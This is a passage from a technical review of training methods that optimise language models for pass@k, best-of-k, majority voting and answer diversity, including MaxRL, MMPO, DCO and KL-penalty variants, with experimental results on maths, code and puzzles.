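An earlier method, from *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), treats the whole batch as a single set, so k = n. It gives each answer a credit equal to the best reward in the batch minus the best reward among the other answers. If exactly one answer is correct, it gets a credit of 1 and the others get zero. If two or more are correct, removing any one of them leaves the best reward unchanged, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At k = 8, a batch has exactly one correct answer 39% of the time when p = 1/8, 7% of the time when p = 0.01 and 3% of the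 time when p = 0.5. Making n larger than k makes better use of the samples. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, two correct answers would still get a credit of 1/3 each under the second version in the table.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the average credit from every answer. They call this variant biased because it no longer estimates the gradient of pass@k. For right-or-wrong rewards, its expected value is the gradient of pass@(k-1), so a run with k = 8 optimizes pass@7.

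Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k answers, so training exactly for pass@256 would take at least 256 answers per prompt.

### Near-identical credits by another route

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simpler method, which divides the sampled answers into separate groups of k and gives every answer the reward of the best answer in its group. This uses the samples inefficiently, since 32 answers form only eight groups of four.

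Next, they drew the groups at random from the same pool, so that one answer could belong to several groups. Sampling 32 answers and drawing 32 random groups from them gave about the same pass@k as sampling 128 answers and splitting them into 32 separate groups. Finally, they derived a formula for the average over all possible groups, which removes the randomness of drawing them.

As in GRPO, they also divide by the standard deviation of the groups' rewards. In the example with one correct answer in four, the correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets -1/3. These credits have the same ratio as MaxPO's, and Takashiro and colleagues show that the two methods' credits for any given prompt differ only by a positive factor.

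But that factor varies between prompts, so the division changes their relative weights. With large batches and k = 8, the exact gradient gives a prompt with p = 0.01 about 119 times as much weight as one with p = 0.5. After the division, it gets about 28 times as much.

### Graded rewards

The same approach works when answers earn partial scores. The target is then the expected best-of-k reward, which Walder and Karkhanis call max@k. An answer's credit is the average amount by which it improves on the best of the other answers in its set.

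Suppose four programs pass 20%, 50%, 60% and 100% of the unit tests, and k = 2. The best program improves on the other three by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the total by the six possible pairs gives it a credit of 0.283. The second-best program gets 0.083, the third gets 0.05 and the worst gets nothing. A program that fails some tests can still earn credit, but much less than the best one.

Training for max@k also favors riskier answers. In a toy problem from Walder and Karkhanis, the policy chooses a number with some random error. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero above 1. A policy trained for one answer has to aim well below 1 to avoid overshooting. As k grows, the best aim moves closer to 1, because one answer just under 1 gives a high score even if several others overshoot.

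### Results on code, maths and puzzles

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on about 13,000 competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The table shows the model's results on the CodeContests test set and on the hard problems of TACO, another programming benchmark.

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@100 | TACO hard, pass@1 | TACO hard, pass@100 |
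|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one answer | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| For eight answers | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| For eight answers, biased variant | 19.3% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 7.0% | 21.9% |

Training for the best of eight answers also raised pass@100 but lowered pass@1 somewhat. Pass@8 fell during ordinary training but rose from the start under the other two methods. With PPO as the underlying algorithm, the biased variant did best, reaching a pass@100 of 56.3% on CodeContests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary PPO. The differences were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved fewer problems more than once and so gained less from shifting training away from those problems.

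The benefit was less clear in maths. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with k = 4 and found a slight gain in pass@4 on the MATH training problems, mostly on the harder ones, but ordinary training did about as well on the test problems. The 70B model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, so it had little left to learn from them. On HARP, a harder set of maths problems, training for four answers clearly improved the 70B model's pass@4 on the training problems.

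Walder and Karkhanis used batches of 16 answers and compared training for k = 8 with training for one answer. Their coding models trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They also used the easy public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model and test | pass@1, trained for 1 | pass@1, trained for 8 | pass@16, trained for 1 | pass@16, trained for 8 |
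|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On the puzzles, training for k = 8 raised even pass@1 by a large margin. Ordinary training stalled, and Gemma found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles over the whole run, compared with 84% when it trained for k = 8. The single-set method of Tang and colleagues, with k = 16, reached a pass@1 of only 6% with Gemma and 8% with Llama. An entropy bonus did no better.

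The runs also differ in how they credit answers. When training for one answer, Walder and Karkhanis subtracted the average reward of the other answers, which makes wrong answers less likely. When training for the best of eight, they used credits that are never negative. This could explain some of the difference on the puzzles, since subtracting the average gives a model that rarely succeeds mostly negative updates whenever one answer in a batch is correct.

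Because k can take any value up to n, it can change during training. In one run, Walder and Karkhanis set k to 8 for the first 1,500 steps and to 1 after that. The final model had a higher pass@k than a model trained the ordinary way at every k above 1, with no loss of pass@1.

Chen, Qin and colleagues report a similar benefit from training in stages. They took a model already trained with ordinary RLVR and continued training it with pass@k as the reward. Pass@k kept improving, while pass@1 held steady or rose. They then gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct another stage of ordinary RLVR, after which it scored higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles.

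Takashiro and colleagues tested whether MaxPO's lower noise matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for k = 2 and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks. With MaxPO, pass@256 was 5.2% higher for Qwen and 2.4% higher for Llama than with the credits of Walder and Karkhanis. An approximate measure of gradient noise in the Llama runs was 77.4% lower. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive at very small k. MaxPO needs at least k + 1 answers per prompt because it forms sets that leave one answer out.

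### Combining many values of k

A developer who trains for pass@8 has to accept that prompts with p = 0.5 hardly count, even though users who sample once or twice would benefit from progress on them. One solution is to train for many values of k at once. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that a familiar objective already does this. For any p above zero,

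log p = -[(1 - p) + (1 - p)^2/2 + (1 - p)^3/3 + ...].

Each power (1 - p)^k in the expansion of log p equals 1 minus pass@k, so maximising log p raises pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k. This is maximum likelihood, the standard principle in supervised learning, which makes the observed correct answers as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which corresponds to pass@1.

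The weight on each prompt is the sum, over k, of the pass@k weight divided by k. Summing over all k gives 1/p. If the sum stops at k = T, the weight is pass@T divided by p.

MaxRL makes a simple change to ordinary training, which adds up the updates from the correct answers and divides by the number of answers sampled, n. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers instead. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its update then counts in full rather than as one sixteenth. Tajwar and colleagues prove that this gives the gradient of the sum up to T = n, so extra samples change the objective as well as reducing noise. Their practical version also subtracts 1/n from each answer's credit and skips prompts with no correct answer. Together these changes lower T to n - 1, so with only two answers per prompt the method is the same as ordinary training.

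*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each value of k the same coefficient instead of 1/k. Its method, Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), minimises the sum of (1 - p)^k for k from 1 to T. Adding 1 to this sum gives the expected number of attempts until the first success, with the count capped at T + 1. For example, this is 1.94 when p = 0.5 and T = 4.

The table compares the weight each objective gives to a prompt. Only the ratios within a row matter, because scaling a whole row has the same effect as changing the training step size. The GRPO row assumes large groups.

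| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| MaxRL, T = 8 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| MMPO, T = 8 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation already gives more weight to hard prompts, but it also gives very easy prompts more weight than those of medium difficulty. MaxRL and MMPO give more weight to hard prompts while still training on the others.

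Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train on the exact likelihood. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed the exact method, while ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress even with 1,024 samples. They then trained a small network on a million different mazes to find paths through them. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better at every k than RLOO with 128.

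The results differed when a model with 360 million parameters trained repeatedly on the same problems, for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes, and their pass@k fell far below the starting model's. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them after about 30 passes, and kept pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run.

The largest test used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with 16 answers to each of about 50,000 maths prompts. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 on the four benchmarks. Its pass@k was better than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. Changing the objective therefore removed most of the loss at large k without lowering pass@1.

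Zhang, Xie and colleagues used the same two base models with a smaller set of 7,500 problems, eight answers per problem and T = 4. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 27.2% |
| GRPO | 33.9% | 45.0% |
| For pass@3 | 34.1% | 45.9% |
| MaxRL | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| MMPO | 34.7% | 47.6% |

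For the larger model, MMPO also raised pass@16 to 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO. MaxRL did worse than GRPO here, and doubling the number of answers per problem to 16 did not close the gap. The ranking of these methods may therefore depend on the training data.

The differences are small for the 1.7B model. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on new problems. Values of T above 4 lowered MMPO's scores considerably, probably because eight answers are too few to estimate the higher powers of 1 - p reliably.

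### Limiting confidence in supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, which is -log p for each reference answer, where p is now the probability the model gives to that answer. This loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, so training continues to raise the model's confidence in answers it would already find within a few attempts. This overconfidence lowered pass@256 in the earlier Llama-3-8B experiment by Chen, Raventós and colleagues.

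They traced some of the harm to easy problems. At two points in the first pass through the data, they calculated how one more training step on unseen problems of a given difficulty would affect a loss based on pass@256. Early in the pass, a step on problems of any difficulty would have lowered this loss. Near the end, the second-easiest problems would no longer have lowered it, and the easiest would have raised it.

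Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces -log p with

-log(1 - (1 - p)^k),

where the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that k samples include the reference answer. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = k p(1 - p)^(k-1) / (1 - (1 - p)^k).

At k = 1 this factor is always 1. At k = 256 it is 0.88 when p = 0.001, 0.58 when p = 1/256, and 0.03 when p = 0.02. Training therefore has little further effect on an example once p is a few times larger than 1/k. Many examples then contribute almost nothing, so Chen, Raventós and colleagues replace them with new ones to keep the batches full.

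DCO made the fine-tuned Llama model much less confident in its most likely answers. No single training k was best for every number of attempts. Models trained with a large k did poorly with only a few attempts, and the best pass@k usually came from a model trained with a similar k. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-70B.

When the model writes out its reasoning, many different texts lead to the same final answer, so Chen, Raventós and colleagues had to estimate p from samples. After five training passes with k = 64, DCO had a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy (64.3% compared with 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% compared with 9.9%). The gain in pass@64 was modest, as expected, because cross-entropy caused much less overconfidence in this setting.

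They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Applying DCO to whole proofs raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to 38.7% with about 4,000 attempts per theorem. Applying it to each step raised it to as much as 39.5%.

In the step-by-step version, k controls roughly how many options the model considers at each step. With k = 8, a particular three-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 512, so 4,000 attempts will almost certainly find it. With k = 32, the probability is about 1 in 33,000, and the same number of attempts will usually miss it. With a larger k, the model can find unusual short proofs, but long ones become harder to reach.

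Models trained with different values of k find different proofs, so combining them helped more than choosing the best one. Five models trained with k from 1 to 32 together proved 43.6% of the MiniF2F theorems and 62.2% of a test set from Lean's own library. A single cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts proved 39.5% and 57.0%.

### Voting and other ways to use the samples

Ousherovitch and Tewari extend this approach to any procedure that turns samples into a final result. Let s be the probability that the procedure succeeds. Compute Aligned Training weights the ordinary reinforcement learning update by the rate at which s rises with p. For supervised training, the weight is this rate times p/s. When the procedure is k attempts with a perfect checker, the reinforcement learning weight is k(1 - p)^(k-1) and the supervised weight is DCO's factor F. When a reward model judges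 the answers, the weight depends on an answer's rank, as in the protein experiments.

Majority voting leads to a different pattern. Suppose the correct answer needs at least m of the k votes to win. The weight for reinforcement learning is then

k × C(k-1, m-1) × p^(m-1) × (1 - p)^(k-m).

With 16 votes and m = 6, a problem's weight is 0.009 at p = 0.05, 3.4 at p = 0.35 and 0.002 at p = 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on problems where the vote is close and nearly ignores those where the result is almost certain. Training for pass@k would still give a problem with p = 0.05 a large weight, because a checker needs only one correct answer.

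Tang and colleagues had already trained for majority voting by giving an answer credit only if removing it would change the winner. A vote with a clear winner therefore produced no update. Training Llama 3 8B this way on MATH, with four votes, seemed to improve both voting accuracy and single-answer accuracy.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested their weights on MATH with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The supervised pass@k models learned to give answers directly, while the voting models learned to write out their reasoning.

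| Training and measure | Ordinary training | Aligned training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, pass@64 | 59.8% | 67.6% (for k = 64) |
| Supervised, majority of 64 | 23.9% | 26.2% (for k = 16) |
| Reinforcement learning, pass@32 | 35.8% | 40.0% (for k = 16) |
| Reinforcement learning, majority of 16 | 19.2% | 23.0% (for k = 4) |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the voting results are weaker evidence than the pass@64 result. The best voting models were trained with fewer votes than the test used. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that the updates become noisier as k grows.

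The weight for pass@k is exact, but the weight for voting is approximate because the number of votes needed to win, m, depends on how the wrong answers are divided. If 40% of answers are correct, the correct answer will usually win when the others are scattered, and usually lose when half of all answers share the same mistake. Ousherovitch and Tewari treat m as fixed during each update, so they don't have to estimate the probability of every rival answer. In reinforcement learning they estimate m from the sampled answers, and in supervised training they choose it by trial. More complex procedures, such as searching a tree of partial solutions, may have no simple formula connecting p to the final result.

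## What does training for k answers cost the single answer?

Training for k answers lowered pass@1 in several of the experiments above, as it did when Walder and Karkhanis tested Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval. This is puzzling because the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction on any one prompt.

Barakat and colleagues found that the explanation is what they call prompt interference. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves it on one prompt can make it worse on another. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small step along the gradient for one lowers p, the chance of a right answer, on the other.

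### How a hard prompt can lower the average

Suppose a training set has four easy prompts with p = 0.80 and one hard prompt with p = 0.05. A small training step on any easy prompt raises p by 1 point on each easy prompt and lowers it by 1 point on the hard one, so average pass@1 rises by 0.6 points. A small step on the hard prompt raises p by 2 points on that prompt but lowers it by 1 point on each easy prompt, so average pass@1 falls by 0.4 points. Barakat and colleagues call this average effect the prompt's agreement with the pass@1 gradient.

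Ordinary training weights all prompts equally, and the plain average of the agreements can't be negative. Pass@k training weights each prompt by k(1 - p)^(k-1), and a small step lowers pass@1 exactly when the average of the agreements under these weights is negative.

| k | Weight of each easy prompt | Weight of the hard prompt | Weighted average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.40 |
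| 2 | 0.40 | 1.90 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.71 | -0.16 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 5.59 | -0.45 |

At k = 8, the hard prompt determines almost all of a training step. If the step raises p from 5% to 7% on that prompt and lowers it from 80% to 79% on the easy prompts, average pass@1 falls from 65.0% to 64.6%, while pass@8 rises from 86.7% to 88.8%. Pass@8 on the easy prompts barely changes, because eight attempts with a 79% chance of success each almost never all fail.

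Barakat and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the gradients conflict for every k above

1 + log[(1 - q)B / (qm)] / log[(1 - ε) / (1 - δ)].

q is the share of prompts with harmful updates, m is the least harm any of them does, and B is an upper bound on how much any other prompt helps. The highest p among the harmful prompts is ε, and the lowest p among the rest is δ. In the example, the formula gives 2.15, which is why the sign changes between k = 2 and k = 3. The formula requires every harmful prompt to be harder than all the others, which may not be true of real training data. If the harmful prompts were the easy ones, training for pass@k would reduce their weight and protect pass@1. If no two prompts interfere negatively, the gradients for different values of k never conflict.

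### Evidence from language models

To test the explanation, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps, each with a different sample of 2,000 MATH problems, and tested on 500 other problems. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if opposite.

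| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | -0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | -0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | -0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | -0.25 |

Training raised pass@8 by 1.65 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.40, each with a margin of error of about half a point. The model's single answers therefore became less accurate than they were before training. This is a stronger result than the HumanEval comparison, which was between two trained models, because the one trained for eight answers might simply have made less progress on problems it already solved half the time.

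The cosine turned negative as pass@1 began to fall, as the theory predicts. But Barakat and colleagues did not remove the harmful prompts to see whether pass@1 would recover, or run ordinary training for comparison. They tested one small model on one kind of task at one value of k. They point out that the theory describes single steps, so pass@1 could level off or recover later in training.

They measured the gradients of two larger models without training them. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they compared 86 problems it solved less than 10% of the time with 464 it solved more than 85% of the time. The average agreement was +0.0028 with equal weights and -0.0011 with pass@k weights. It also went from positive to negative for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These tests left out problems of medium difficulty and used only the parameters of the final hidden layer, so they show that a conflict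 is possible but not how common it is in full training.

Measurements on code are harder to interpret. Barakat and colleagues found negative interference in 5.6% of problem pairs for a small Qwen model on HumanEval, and in 23.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on 60 short Python problems. In the HumanEval pair with the strongest interference, the model solved both problems in every sample. When the success probability p is almost 1, its true gradient is almost zero, so the interference measured for this pair is probably mostly sampling noise.

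### The same trade in the other direction

Shared parameters can also explain why ordinary training lowers pass@k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a policy as a mix of solution strategies that it uses in the same proportions on every prompt. Suppose strategy A solves three quarters of the prompts, strategy B solves the remaining quarter, and the policy starts by using each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training raises the share of A to 90%, pass@1 rises to 70% and pass@8 falls to 89.2%.

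Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some prompts, any update that raises pass@1 must lower p on at least one prompt. A developer could limit these drops by requiring p on every prompt to stay above a fraction γ of its starting value. In this example, the best possible pass@1 is 0.75 - 0.25γ, so setting γ = 1 removes the whole gain. The trade-off can disappear if one strategy works nearly as well as the specialised ones on all prompts.

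Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't raise pass@1 without lowering pass@k at large k, but the proof assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed. A real model may also learn to carry out a strategy more reliably, which could raise both measures. Liu did not train a language model to test the theory. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) reports that a method that anchors training to the base model had higher pass@1 and coverage than matched GRPO runs. Ordinary GRPO may therefore lose more coverage than it has to in order to raise pass@1.

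### Prompts that give pass@k nothing to learn from

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for measuring a model but unsuitable as a training objective. One reason is that it provides no signal when every sampled answer is wrong. If p = 0.001, all 16 answers in a batch are wrong 98% of the time. The pass@8 weight on such a prompt is almost 8, but in those batches it multiplies an estimated gradient of zero. Ordinary RLVR has the same problem, so this objection shows only that training for pass@k does not fix it.

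Yu's other reason is that extra samples are redundant on prompts the model nearly always solves. If one attempt fails with probability d, pass@k exceeds pass@1 by d - d^k, which is less than one percentage point at p = 0.99. However, GRPO samples a group of answers for every prompt anyway. Yu also says that pass@k provides no separate direction for training, which is true for one prompt but not for an average over prompts, as the five-prompt example shows. The paper contains no experiments.

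Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested training for pass@k on maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Increasing k lowered both the average reward during training and the share of problems that the model solved within eight attempts.

They suggest that k matters little when the model has almost no chance of success, and that pass@k training also gives credit to wrong answers. In their version, an answer gets credit for every successful set of k answers it belongs to. With one correct answer in a batch of eight and k = 4, the correct answer gets 0.50 and each wrong one gets 0.21. At k = 8, all eight get the same credit, so subtracting the average leaves each with zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. Wrong answers get credit because of the way they calculated it. The version that Walder and Karkhanis used in their experiments gives wrong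 answers no credit, and it did well on visual puzzles.

Qu and colleagues had more success by adding the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and telling the model to continue from there. They choose the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once, or a random short one if none works. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without an opening, and never train the model to imitate the human text. The table shows results without an opening on the hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a maths competition.

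| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with guidance, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Guidance raised both pass@1 and pass@16, but it needs a human solution to each problem. Without guidance, adding easy problems reduced pass@1 on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Progress on easy problems held back progress on hard ones, which is the opposite of the interference that Barakat and colleagues describe. Giving hard problems more weight is a reasonable response, but this has no effect until the model produces a correct answer.

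The benefit of guidance seems to depend on the model going back over the human-written opening. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to that opening, it solved more problems with guidance but fewer without guidance. They think revisiting the early steps helps the model learn to reach them by itself.

### Can training avoid the loss?

One remedy is to train for k answers first and for one answer afterwards. Walder and Karkhanis avoided any loss of pass@1 by lowering k from 8 to 1 partway through a run. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested a similar sequence on logic puzzles and on questions with images, for which they used Seed1.5-VL-Small, a ByteDance model. The table shows pass@1.

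| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one answer | 12.9% | 45.2% | 63.7% |
| For k answers | 17.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| For k answers, then for one | 30.8% | 46.8% | 64.4% |

Training for k answers slightly lowered pass@1 in the two stronger models, but the second stage more than made up for it. In the 7B model, pass@1 was higher than after ordinary training even before the second stage. On AIME 2025, for example, it was 7.1% compared with 5.4%. However, no model in the comparison went through two stages of ordinary training, so some of the final improvement may come from training for longer.

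Another remedy is to combine the objectives. In the five-prompt example, an update weighted 60% on the pass@1 gradient and 40% on the pass@8 gradient raises both measures. Some mixture will raise both if the step is small enough, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which would give a cosine of -1. The cosine for the model that Barakat and colleagues trained was only -0.25, so its loss of accuracy was probably avoidable. They suggest capping the weights on hard prompts, reducing the weight of prompts that harm pass@1, or blocking updates that would lower it, but have not tested these ideas.

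The methods in the previous section that combine many values of k already work somewhat like this, and they mostly matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1.

Training for k answers can also raise pass@1 and pass@k together when ordinary training has stalled, as it had on the visual puzzles. Ordinary training solved so few of them that there was little accuracy to lose.

Coordinating the answers makes the trade-off sharper. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* trains five adapters (small sets of weights added to a shared model) and takes one answer from each. On Sudoku, this raised pass@5 from 74.2% to 80.3%. Exactly one adapter solved the puzzle in 44% of cases, and all five did in only 6%. These figures imply that the average adapter solves between 27% and 39% of the puzzles, so a user who takes an answer from only one adapter loses most of the benefit.

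### When the loss matters

Barakat and colleagues note that pass@1 remains important when there is little time or money for extra attempts, when no reliable checker exists, and when a system needs a dependable single answer to fall back on. With a reliable checker, a second attempt can be enough to make training for several answers the better choice. In the HumanEval experiment, Llama trained for eight answers was 3.8 points behind Llama trained for one answer at k = 1, but 0.9 points ahead at k = 2 and 5.7 points ahead at k = 8. Training for k = 2 still lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points, so choosing a smaller k avoided only a minority of the loss.

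Suppose a developer gives some requests eight attempts with a perfect checker and the rest one attempt. With the HumanEval figures, the model trained for eight answers would solve more problems overall if more than 40% of requests get eight attempts. In the run by Barakat and colleagues, where pass@1 fell by more than pass@8 rose, the trained model would solve more problems than its starting model only if that share is above 59%.

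## Can a model's answers be kept varied without training on pass@k?

Training for pass@k gives a rare correct answer no more credit than a common one on the same prompt. Other methods try to keep the model producing a wider range of correct answers by changing the penalty, the reward, the model's weights, the training problems or the sampling method.

### A penalty for dropping answers

The usual KL penalty, called the reverse KL, averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from the policy in training, so an answer that this policy no longer gives drops out of the average. The forward KL averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over answers sampled from the reference policy, so it includes every answer that the reference policy gives.

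Suppose the reference policy gives two correct answers, A and B, equally often, and training makes B rarer.

| Share of B after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The reverse KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, even if the policy drops B altogether. The forward KL grows without limit as B disappears. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this holds for any set of answers with positive probability under the target distribution. It also proves that minimising the forward KL is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on samples from that distribution.

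Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use this difference to protect what a model can already do. They sample eight answers to each training problem from the starting model and count the problem as mastered if at least six are correct (seven for Qwen models). On mastered problems, the model trains only on the penalty. With the forward KL, this means imitating a correct answer from the starting model. On the other problems, it trains only on the reward. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average.

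The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark it trained for, and Spider is a different one. For the single answer, the model chooses the most likely token at each step.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
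| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| JS, penalty and reward on all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

On Bird, the forward KL did no better than the reverse KL at k = 16. It did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger on maths, which the training did not cover. Across six maths benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64, average pass@k was 60.4% before training, 52.4% after GRPO, 48.5% with the reverse KL and 61.0% with the forward KL. The main benefit of the forward KL therefore seems to be that the model forgets less. Only the version in the last row had a higher pass@16 on Bird than the starting model, and its single answers were less accurate than GRPO's.

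The gains were smaller when Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on maths. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven benchmarks was 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO and 70.7% with JS. On AIME 2025, JS lowered pass@64 from 56.7% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem, and GRPO lowered it further.

Li, Zhou and colleagues' explanation, that the reverse KL pushes the policy towards a single answer, doesn't fully account for the results. Like the reverse KL, the JS divergence levels off (at 0.22 in the two-answer example), yet it did about as well as the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty need not produce a varied policy. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer the probability β × π_ref/(λ - R), where R is the reward and the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two correct answers therefore keep their original probability ratio, as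 they do under the reverse KL.

In the earlier example, the policy starts with two correct answers at 20% and 10%. A forward KL penalty with β = 0.15 raises them to 60% and 30%, as does a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.33. If training reached the best policy, the choice between these two penalties would make no difference, so any advantage must come from the path training takes or from the limits of the model. The evidence is also mixed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better for maths with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that the forward KL kept the model too random.

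### A larger reward for rare answers

A penalty that preserves the starting ratios also keeps rare correct answers rare, as *SAGE* (2026) points out for the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by adding extra reward for good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example with β = 0.33, the second correct answer would need an extra reward of 0.23, and the best policy would then give each correct answer 46% of the time. They report that the method made language models' answers more varied without lowering quality.

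Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This cancels the factor p_i, the answer's probability, that favors common answers in ordinary training. The score z_i then changes at the rate

r_i - p_i × (sum of all rewards).

The rate is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with equal reward end up equally likely, even if one was more common at the start.

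In practice, the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose five of eight answers solve a problem by a common method, one solves it by a rare method and two are wrong. If each method counts as an outcome, the common and rare methods have frequencies of 5/8 and 1/8, so their rewards are 1.6 and 8 respectively. The table shows the credits after subtracting the group's mean. The last row uses a reward for difference, which the next part explains.

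| Reward | Common correct method | Rare correct method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.25 | +0.25 | -0.75 |
| Divided by frequency | -0.40 | +6.00 | -2.00 |
| Multiplied by difference from the group | +0.04 | +0.61 | -0.39 |

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding every causal graph that fits some data. It raised the share of valid solutions that the model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical programs. The method also generated 1,580 distinct molecules that met a high standard, compared with 418 for the existing method. It needs enough answers per group to tell common outcomes from rare ones. With four answers per group instead of 16, the model found only 18% of the valid causal graphs.

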